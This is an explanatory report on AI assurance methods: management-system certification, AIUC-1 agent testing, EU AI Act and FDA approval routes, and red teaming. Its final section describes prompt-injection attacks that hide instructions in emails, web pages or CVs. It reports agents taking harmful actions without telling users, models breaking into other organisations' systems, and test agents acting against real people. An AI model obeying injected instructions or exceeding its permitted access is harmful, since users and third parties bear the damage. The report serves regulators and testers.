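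Amazon Web Services (AWS) has gone through the first part of this cycle. In November 2024 it announced an accredited certificate covering four AI services, including Amazon Bedrock, and a year later it reported a first surveillance audit with "no findings". This is the company's own account, and the result applies only to what the auditors sampled. It gives customers little information about AWS services outside the certificate's scope.

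### Who checks the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets minimum qualifications for auditors. Each needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. Each must also have spent at least ten days auditing management systems, or completed three such audits, in the past five years. A team leader normally needs experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year of publication, three information security audits can count instead.

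A year of AI experience may be enough to check whether a company follows a written procedure, but it seems too little to judge whether a frontier developer's risk assessment has missed something important. The standard partly addresses this by requiring the team as a whole to understand the client's technology and sector, and to be able to trace a serious incident to the part of the management system that failed.

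The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, may not carry out their internal audits, and may not outsource the certification work to another organisation. But the client still chooses and pays the certifier, which gives certifiers a reason to be lenient.

Accreditation is meant to prevent certifiers from competing on leniency. In the UK, UKAS assesses certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006. During its pilot programme, UKAS staff also watched certifiers' auditors at work (known as witnessed assessments) in the UK, the US, China and India. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing the accreditation process and another 12 were at earlier stages.

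UKAS gave its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation to BSI, the British standards and certification company. At least two other bodies have followed. Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) reported ISOQAR's accreditation in March, and LRQA has announced its own. The UKAS pilot has ended, and applications now go through its normal process. Other countries run parallel schemes, and BSI also holds accreditation from the American and Dutch bodies (BSI, 2026). The American body, ANAB, granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. That was ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out, so the earliest accredited certificates, including AWS's, predate the published rules on what an AI auditor must know.

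The number of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is harder to establish. ISO's annual survey is the usual source, but the 2024 edition, as summarised in Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), did not include the standard. The survey counted 1,474,118 valid certificates for quality management, 676,232 for environmental management and 96,709 for information security. A regulator can still check individual certificates, because certifiers must normally confirm a certificate's status and scope to anyone who asks.

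### How a certified company can release a harmful system

Suppose the hiring tool's vendor requires a bias test before each release. The written procedure compares men with women, sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 and requires a manager to sign the result. The auditors pick several releases and find a completed test and a signature for each, so the vendor gets its certificate. Its next release passes the same test but ranks older applicants lower because of their graduation dates, and employers reject thousands of them.

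Nobody at the vendor broke the procedure. A good auditor might have asked why the risk assessment left out age, since auditors must check that the client has identified the controls its risks require. But the certification rules do not require the auditor to test the tool on any CVs. They also prohibit the vendor from using its certificate to suggest that the product conforms to anything, and the certifier must state on the certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products or services.

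Auditors can also miss a skipped test because they check only a sample of releases. Suppose the vendor releases a new version every month and skips the bias test for one of the 12 versions between two yearly audits. An auditor who checks three randomly chosen releases has a 25% chance of picking that one, and would find the problem only after the version had gone on sale.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that two frontier developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also have accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover model development as well as products. As the section on safety frameworks described, the European Commission questioned both companies in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems. This does not prove that either certifier made a mistake, because a company can have a working process for managing risks, suffer a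 serious incident and then use the process to correct its cause. But a regulator would have been wrong to treat the certificates as evidence that the models would stay within their limits. The same paper points out that the standard does not address whether staff understand what they are building, which matters more now that AI writes most of the leading developers' code.

### Adding tests of the system

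The obvious remedy is to audit the organisation and also test its product. In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures AI agents, launched a joint offering that does both. They claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). This is a sales claim, and its least convincing part is that the review is independent.

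The offering combines SOC 2 and AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that AICPA is consulting on changes to the criteria. AIUC-1 is AIUC's certification for AI agents, with more than 50 controls, a yearly audit and quarterly technical tests.

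For the hiring tool, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask whether the vendor has a procedure for dealing with applicants who hide instructions in their CVs. A SOC 2 examiner might check who can change the tool's scoring instructions. If the tool counts as an agent, an AIUC-1 tester could submit a CV with hidden text and see whether the tool obeys it. Of the three checks, only the AIUC-1 test would reveal that a well-documented defence does not work.

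| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | How the organisation manages AI | Controls over information systems | A particular AI agent and its controls |
| Who wrote the criteria | ISO and IEC | AICPA | AIUC |
| Who does the work | Certifier | Licensed accountant | AIUC tests, an audit firm collects other evidence |
| Who approves the assessor | Accreditation body, such as UKAS | Licensing authorities, under AICPA's rules | AIUC |
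| Tests of AI behaviour | Not required | Not required | Every quarter |

Sellers describe the tests as demanding. In announcing its own AIUC-1 certificate, Fieldguide (2026), a company that makes AI software for auditors, said that certification involves "thousands of adversarial scenarios" drawn from real incidents. The announcement includes praise from Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC approved. The number of scenarios is weak evidence of their quality, because a thousand variations on one trick could be less informative than ten different attacks. A regulator would also need to know the pass mark and how many agents fail.

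Zeltser makes the sharpest criticism in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. AIUC writes the criteria, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, which took payment from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The vendor also chooses the auditor and, because AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", decides which agent to certify. Documents alone can satisfy some controls on safety and social effects.

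AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is reasonable, but AIUC bears no insured loss from an agent whose owner buys a certificate and no policy, and a business's insurance claims may not reflect harm to people who never sue, such as rejected job applicants. Insurance could still help regulators if AIUC published claims for similar certified and uncertified agents, because outsiders could then begin to see whether passing the tests predicts fewer losses.

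AIUC also updates its criteria every quarter, according to Sensiba, which sells AIUC-1 audits. This helps the tests keep up with new attacks, but it makes the certificate awkward to write into law, because legislators would be letting a private company change the requirement. Companies with a commercial interest can help shape those changes. For example, KPMG, which has certified one of its own AI systems, is joining the consortium that helps develop the standard.

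Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the joint offering a promising step but adds that better methods cannot guarantee credible results unless the assessors are competent and independent. Because her firm sells these services, her praise is less persuasive than her caveat, which applies to her own firm as much as to its competitors.

### What certificates achieved in other fields

Older management standards offer some evidence on whether certification has effects beyond paperwork. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted the quality standard ISO 9001 with those that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and wages. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

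Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining the environmental standard ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Because facilities choose whether to join, and better-run ones may be keener to do so, they used a statistical model to adjust for that choice. Neither study assigned certificates at random, and matching or modelling can only partly rule out that better companies seek certification.

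The environmental result is encouraging for AI regulators, but the facilities also faced binding pollution limits and government inspections. Certification may have helped them meet rules the government was already enforcing. AI developers face few comparable limits, so a similar certificate could achieve less. The clearest gains from ISO 9001 were in sales and company survival, which companies want anyway, while the effect on injuries was small. Regulators care most about harm to people outside the company, who have even less influence over the company than its employees do.

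Information security would be the closest comparison for AI, but simple counts of breaches could mislead. A certified company may detect and report more of its breaches, and so look less secure than a company that fails to notice its breaches. A fair study would need an outcome that outsiders can measure in both certified and uncertified companies, such as how long known flaws stay open on public-facing systems.

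### What a regulator can do with the certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 certification has a better-defined method and a better supply of competent assessors than most AI assurance, because it has detailed audit rules and a growing group of accredited certifiers. Its reliability is less certain. Accreditors watch auditors at work, but a regulator would learn more by sending two certifiers to the same company and comparing their verdicts. The main weakness is validity, because the audit measures the quality of a company's processes rather than the behaviour of its products, which is what the public cares about.

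A certifier must suspend the certificate of a company that seriously or persistently fails to meet the requirements, and withdraw the certificate or reduce its scope if the company does not fix the problem in time. But the audit report is confidential, and a company that finds certification inconvenient can usually give it up. A regulator that relies on certificates should therefore require companies to hand over the full audit reports and the statement of applicability, and require certifiers to report suspensions.

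A management system certificate is a good source of information about how a company manages AI. It can also support a company's claim that it met a duty to have a risk management process, if the certified scope includes the system in question. A regulator could reasonably inspect the paperwork of certified companies less often and use that time to test their products, but it should not use the certificate to approve a release.

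The certificate also gives no presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act. That presumption comes from following harmonised standards, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one. NABCB's checklist states that a management system audit is "not a legal compliance audit", so buyers should be careful with marketing that links certificates to the Act. Sensiba, for example, advertises that AIUC-1 "operationalizes" the EU AI Act. That claim describes the content of the controls and has no legal effect.

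## Product approval in the EU AI Act and for medical devices

A certified vendor can still sell a bad product, so some laws require product approval. Under these laws, a system must pass a check against legal requirements before the company may sell it. The EU's AI Act and US medical device law both use this approach. The regulator checks medical devices in the US, while for most high-risk AI in the EU, the company that built the system checks it.

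### Two routes for high-risk systems

The AI Act's approval rules apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI in products that other EU laws regulate, such as medical devices and lifts. The second is AI for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web overview of the law, lists examples including exam scoring, credit scoring and "CV-sorting software for recruitment", so the hiring tool belongs to the second group.

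Under Annex VI of the Act ("internal control"), the provider assesses its own system. The provider is whoever puts the system on the market under its own name, which here is the vendor. Under Annex VII, a notified body reviews the system and the provider's quality management. A notified body is an organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out such reviews.

| System | Who checks it before sale |
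|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit, education, benefits and policing | The provider (Annex VI) |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied the relevant standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body (Annex VII) |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law names, often a notified body |

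Biometric systems here are those that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Their providers can avoid outside review only by following harmonised standards or "common specifications", which the Commission can write as a fallback. If neither exists, the provider must use a notified body. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority or an EU institution, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place (Zenner, 2024). These authorities are public bodies that oversee products already on sale.

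### The hiring tool's path to a CE mark

The vendor first has to decide whether its tool is high-risk. A system on the Annex III list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is never exempt. A tool that ranks applicants by their work history profiles them, so the vendor has to comply.

The vendor then writes a technical file describing the tool's purpose and design, the data behind it, the tests and their results, the known risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and any planned changes. Smaller firms may use a simplified version, which notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendments extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 staff and up to €150 million in turnover or €129 million in assets, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

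The Annex VI procedure is short, and no outsider has to read the technical file before the tool is sold. The vendor checks that its quality management system complies with the Act, that the tool, as documented in the technical file, meets the requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and oversight, and that its development process and monitoring plan match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool (digitally, for software) and registers it in an EU database.

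After the sale, the vendor keeps the file for ten years, monitors how the tool performs and reports serious incidents. The market surveillance authority can demand the file and the training data, and the source code if other ways of checking have failed. It can also order the vendor to fix the tool or take it off the market. A national authority would have this role for the hiring tool. If the developer of the underlying model sold its own hiring tool, the EU's AI Office would supervise that tool instead. Orrick explains that the amendments gave the office sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

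A CE mark on the hiring tool therefore means that the vendor has declared its own product compliant and accepted liability for that declaration. Buyers can tell whether a notified body assessed a system by looking for that body's identification number next to the mark.

Under Annex VII, a notified body would review the same file much more strictly. It gets the training and test data, can ask for more tests or run its own, and can examine the trained model if nothing else settles whether the system complies. Its certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, and the provider needs the notified body's approval for changes that could affect compliance.

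The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number, so even an outside reviewer would have no fixed threshold to apply, and a vendor assessing itself could choose its own threshold and pass. The Act does require the vendor to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination. A bias test that left out age, like the certified vendor's, would therefore be a breach, but someone would have to read the file to discover it.

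No one yet knows how often self-assessment goes wrong, because the duties for Annex III systems start only in December 2027. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their providers substantially modify them later, so some may never have to. Those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid large changes afterwards, even useful ones.

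### One standard with legal force

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn words like "appropriate" into criteria a company can test against. The Commission requests a standard from the European standards bodies, reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

The harmonised standards are very late. In May 2023 the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver them by April 2025, and it later extended the deadline to August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines and that one harmonised standard had come out.

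That standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems for companies that provide AI. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims that it "changes everything", which is hard to accept. The standard covers Article 17 of the Act, the duty to have a quality management system. A vendor that follows it is presumed to meet that duty, but there is no presumption that its tool is accurate or its data sound. The limits of management system certificates apply here too, although the presumption gives EN 18286 a legal effect that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks.

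According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on July 12, 2026, but it became applicable as a harmonised standard only on October 14, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision. Companies could not rely on the standard for a presumption of conformity before October 14.

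The remaining drafts are at various points in the process. A data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government site on standards and quality, counts 18 publications by the responsible committee, JTC 21, and 35 more in development. The number 18 looks reassuring until one sees that it includes technical reports and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists. The drafts that matter most for the hiring tool came out for comment in 2026:

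| Draft | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Out for comment since May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment since May 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | German comment period ended November 11, 2026 |

iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry, lists January 12, 2027 as the cybersecurity standard's publication date, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* covers the logging draft. The German dates come from DIN (2026), the national standards body.

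EN 18286 is the only precedent for how long the remaining standards will take. In October 2025 its comment period was a few weeks away, and it was cited in the Official Journal about a year later. At that pace, the risk management standard would be cited in late summer 2027, a few months before vendors must comply. An estimate based on one precedent is uncertain, and the Commission could also reject a draft.

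CEN and CENELEC normally send a draft standard out for comment and then put it to a formal vote. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional and temporary" measure they have used to speed this up. A draft that does well at the comment stage skips the vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version, so the first version could gain legal force with faults that commenters have already pointed out. The Commission's review is the main protection against this.

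### Who writes the standards

A cited standard decides what counts as compliance, so it matters who drafts it. A hiring software company with a seat on the committee could argue for a bias test that its own product passes, and outsiders cannot easily find out whether this happens. In an April 2026 letter to the Commission's president, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho raised the lack of public access to JTC 21's agendas, minutes and membership.

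Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, had complained to her in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the committee. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

In its reply, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private, market-led activity and said it may not interfere with technical content as long as the result fits the law. As controls, it pointed to the seven officials who observe JTC 21 without a vote, a review of all the drafts by a dozen staff in February 2025, and its power to refuse to cite a standard that falls short. But when the group asked for the affiliations and minutes, the department responsible said it did not hold them. The Commission can therefore judge whether a draft fits the Act, but it would struggle to show the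 public who shaped it.

Anjinho closed the case on November 25, 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records that she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the standards' substance. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more open procedures and made several suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) made the request public two days later. The request does not bind the Commission, and the standards bodies are private organisations outside her remit.

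Her request seems modest given how much legal weight these rules carry. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but it did not decide whether that interest extends to the meetings that produce them. Publishing the list of members would take little effort and need not delay any draft.

### Finding a notified body

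If a standard is delayed, the hiring tool's vendor can still assess itself against the Act's own wording. The maker of a biometric system must use a notified body instead, so each missing standard adds to those bodies' work.

There is less information on the supply of notified bodies. Each EU state must first name an authority to designate them, under rules that have applied since August 2025. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported early on that some states were late in doing this, which risked bottlenecks for reviewers of AI medical devices. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, still described its overview of the national authorities as a work in progress. Neither source gives the number of bodies designated by the end of 2026. The Commission also plans guidelines on the competence these bodies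 need and how states should designate them. Until the guidelines are finished, states could apply different tests of competence, and a provider may choose a notified body from any state.

The overlap between the AI Act and product law matters most to makers of medical devices. Their software usually must be reviewed by a notified body under EU medical device law, and from August 2028 the same review must also cover the AI Act's requirements. The amendments are meant to reduce this overlap. According to Orrick, the Commission must now request standards that cover the AI Act and product laws together, and it can limit the Act's application where a product law already contains equivalent AI rules.

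### How the FDA reviews AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed medical software for decades, so it has a record of results, which the EU cannot yet provide. It sorts devices into three classes by risk and uses three main routes to market.

| Route | When it applies | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
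| De Novo classification | No similar device exists, and the risk is low or moderate | The device is reasonably safe and effective under controls that the FDA sets |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest risk class | Scientific evidence, normally from clinical studies, that it is safe and effective |

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,200 entries by July 2025 and has grown since. About three-quarters are for radiology. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete because the agency identifies devices largely by AI-related terms in their public summaries.

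Roughly 97% of the listed devices came through the 510(k) route, which requires substantial equivalence to an older product, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. This is quick and sensible for a small improvement, but successive comparisons can form a long chain. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger traced these chains in *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices and their 510(k) predicate networks* (2023) and found that more than a third of the cleared AI devices had a device without AI as their direct predicate.

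The De Novo route can produce much better evidence. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorise IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and gives a result without a specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Before the trial, they required the software to detect more than 85% of people with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%.

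Those two figures let a regulator work out what approval would mean. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease. The software would refer 87 of those 100 and miss 13. It would also refer 84 of the 900 healthy people and clear the other 816. Fewer than 2% of the people it cleared would have the disease, and about half of those it referred would be healthy. A health service can decide whether it accepts those errors. Bias audits and management certificates don't give regulators comparable information.

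### The evidence behind authorised devices

Most authorised devices have less evidence behind them. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviews the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the summaries described only retrospective studies, in which the developer runs the software on old records instead of observing its use on new patients. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study. For 93 devices, the summary reported no testing at more than one site, which matters because software can learn patterns specific to one hospital's scanners or patients. A model built for the paper to detect collapsed lungs performed worse at a different hospital.

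A later and larger review had somewhat better results. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorisations (43%). Only 22 had a randomised trial, which is the best way to learn whether patients do better when doctors use the software.

Both reviews relied on public information. Manufacturers send the FDA more evidence than the public summaries include, so some of these devices probably had better evidence than the counts suggest. But hospitals choose software using the same public information, and an unpublished study showing that a device detects disease well is of limited help to a doctor deciding how far to trust it. Some of the software also does simple tasks, such as measuring an organ, for which a randomised trial would be excessive.

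Recalls give a rough view of what happens to devices after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6%). The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

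That last finding fits the idea that weak evidence lets faulty products through, but does not prove it. Large listed companies made about half the devices and accounted for more than 90% of the recalls, perhaps because more hospitals use their products and report faults. Many of the devices were also new, and a device authorised a year ago can only have had an early recall. So the share of recalls that came early may be inflated, and more than 6% of the devices will probably be recalled eventually. A recall also requires someone to notice the fault. If software misses one more tumour in every 20 than it should, a hospital may never find out.

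### Changing a device after approval

A new FDA review for each significant change would slow developers' improvements to their software. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device and, if the FDA authorises both, can make the planned changes without another submission.

In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for a three-part plan for changes. The first part describes each planned change. The second is a protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the manufacturer will release the update and tell users. The third assesses the changes' benefits and risks, including how the changes could interact.

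For example, a manufacturer might sell software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays from one brand of scanner. Its plan might allow retraining on images from two other brands. The protocol could require a test on images from hospitals that supplied no training data, and forbid release unless the new version finds at least 90% of collapsed lungs on images from each brand. Detecting pneumonia as well would be a new intended use, so the manufacturer would have to apply to the FDA again.

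A protocol like this can still fail if the manufacturer gets unlimited attempts. Suppose a retrained version really finds only 88% of collapsed lungs. In a test on 200 patients with a collapsed lung, it would reach the 90% mark by luck more than one time in five. If the manufacturer retrained it into four versions that were no better and tested each on fresh patients, the chance that at least one passed would be almost two in three. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or demand a larger margin after each failure. The reviewer also has to stop small losses from adding up over several updates. US law helps with one version of this problem by requiring a competitor who uses the device as a predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

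The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after sale. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but changes that the provider planned at the first assessment and described in the technical file do not count as substantial. The FDA reads the lung software's plan and can reject it, whereas under Annex VI the hiring tool's vendor writes and approves its own plan.

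### Why approval suits narrow uses

The retinopathy trial was possible because the software had a single intended use, which determined which patients to recruit, what counted as an error and how many errors were acceptable. A general-purpose model has no single use to test. One customer uses it to rank CVs and another to draft contracts, and a third person may ask it for help with a cyberattack. Good results on contracts are little evidence of how well it ranks CVs, and users can always give it a task that nobody tested.

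The second common argument is that general-purpose models change so often that a slow review could approve a product no longer on sale.

Change control plans weaken this second argument considerably. The FDA can authorise changes to diagnostic software in advance, so frequent updates alone do not rule out approval. But these plans work because the software's intended use stays the same and the original test still measures the right thing. The developer of a general-purpose model often cannot describe its next version in advance, because training may produce new abilities, including ones that make new kinds of harm possible. The main obstacle to approval is therefore the breadth of what these models can do, and frequent updates make it worse.

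A regulator could avoid part of the problem by approving a narrower claim, for example that a model's safeguards block requests for help with a particular weapon. Each new version would then have to pass the same test before release, as in a change control plan. The regulator would be approving a safeguard rather than the model, and would need a test as valid for that safeguard as the eye trial was for retinopathy.

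EU law already distinguishes AI systems from general-purpose models. It approves systems with an intended purpose, while developers of general-purpose models have duties but need no approval before release. European Parliament Research reports that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested harmonised standards for these models. Developers are instead directed to the code of practice, which cannot give them a presumption of conformity.

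Relying on intended use leaves a gap, however. The FDA generally goes by the manufacturer's intended use, so a chatbot whose developer makes no medical claims can answer questions about symptoms without FDA review. The AI Act goes further, because an employer that uses a general chatbot to rank applicants can become the provider of a high-risk system and have to write a technical file. This closes the gap in law, but few such employers will realise they have this duty, and a market surveillance authority would have trouble finding them.

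The hiring tool falls between the two cases because its use is narrow enough for a proper trial, but it depends on a model that another company updates. The vendor could stay on one version of the model for as long as the developer offers it, and treat each replacement as a planned change that must pass the original tests. A regulator that wanted real approval for such tools could require this. It would set a maximum acceptable gap in selection rates and a minimum standard for picking suitable candidates, have an independent tester try the tool on applicants from employers that supplied none of the training data, and make the vendor repeat the test whenever the underlying model changes.

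## Red teaming

In red teaming, people or programs try to cheat an AI system to find its faults. A trial of a hiring tool on honest applicants would show a regulator how it treats ordinary CVs, but not how it responds to cheating. Red teaming is good at finding faults, but if a team finds none, that is much weaker evidence that the tool has none than most readers of its report would assume.

### From threat model to retest

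A red-team exercise starts with a threat model, which sets out who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change. For the hiring tool, the attacker might be an applicant who wants an undeserved place on the shortlist, controls only their own CV and never sees the scores. The team also decides in advance what counts as a successful attack, such as getting an altered CV into the top 20 when the honest version ranks below 100.

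A success rate means little without these definitions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because the studies counted different things. If an attack works on 2% of tries, a team that counts each try separately will report 2%, while a team that counts 50 tries as one success if any of them works will report about 64%.

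The rules of engagement define what testers may touch, when they must stop and whom they should call. The hiring tool's testers would work on a copy with invented applicants, so that no real applicant loses an interview. The rules matter even more when the tester is an AI agent. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents it had given internet access for a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people. It paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, before resuming most of its work, the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed their design.

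During the exercise, the team logs every attempt, including failed ones. It then rates each finding by how much harm it could do, how many people it could affect, and how easily an attacker could repeat it. A trick that lifts one applicant by three places matters less than one that anybody could copy from a web forum to reach the top. The vendor fixes the worst faults first, and the team retests with the original attacks and variations on them. The team should also check that honest CVs still get sensible ranks, because a tool that rejects every unusual CV would resist attack but be useless.

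If an attack fails on a single retest, that is weak evidence of a fix, because AI systems do not respond the same way every time. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful attacks on the same models, and many failed the second time. If an attack works half the time and the vendor has fixed nothing, it will still fail a single retest half the time, but it will fail all of five retests only about 3% of the time.

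### Experts, crowds and machines

A small expert team can spend days on one system and work out why its defences fail. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing, reports how long AISI's experts took to break the safeguards against biological misuse on two systems released six months apart. They broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack. But there are few such experts, and any one team has a limited stock of ideas.

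A public competition brings in far more ideas, usually by offering prizes, but the organisers give up control over which models and scenarios participants attack.

Automated red teaming uses an AI model as the attacker. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) finds that it costs less than manual testing, scales better and is more consistent, although a success rate from one session may not be reproducible in the next. OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, by pitting it against models that were learning to resist it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attacker found more working attacks than human testers had in the same competition scenarios. The attacker also manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting a price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

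Wallace and colleagues concede that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. A regulator would probably want automated red teaming for broad coverage, along with human testers to find attacks it misses. The regulator would also have to ask whether outside assessors have an automated attacker as good as the developer's.

### Results of the large exercises

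In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with $171,800 in prizes, sponsored by AISI and several AI developers. Participants tried to make AI agents break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records. AI judges scored the attempts, and experts from AISI and its American counterpart heard appeals. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour tested.

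Gray Swan ran a second competition in late 2025 with AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Dziemian and colleagues analysed the results. This time, participants hid instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave its user no sign of it. Again, every model failed at least once.

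The first of the three exercises in the table covered the most models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes the automated exercise, which needed no human experts to produce its attacks and counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed.

| Exercise | Testers | Models | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 people | 22 | 1.8 million | Over 62,000 |
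| Competition, late 2025 | 464 people | 13 | About 272,000 | 8,648 |
| Automated campaign, 2026 | AI attacker | 3 | Hundreds of thousands | 3,217 |

In the second competition, success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking is more informative than the rates. The overall rate depends on which attempts are counted, since the 8,648 successes are 3% of all attempts but 13% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. Attackers could also see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which a real attacker usually could not, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for this kind of one-step attack. Several of the paper's authors work for companies whose models were in the competition, but the organisers hid the models' names from participants, which makes it harder to see how those companies could have influenced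 the ranking.

### Why finding nothing proves little

Suppose a team makes n independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and all of them fail. The probability of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 clean attempts, the true success rate could therefore still be about 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To lower the bound to one in a million, a team would need 3 million clean attempts on a single system, more than participants in the 2025 competition made on all 22 models combined.

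Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this kind of calculation both to defend testing and to criticise it. A clean result is strong evidence when the harm is fairly common. After 520 clean prompts, the odds that a system fails 1% of the time rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14. The odds that it fails 0.1% of the time rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur compared eight test suites with these limits and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

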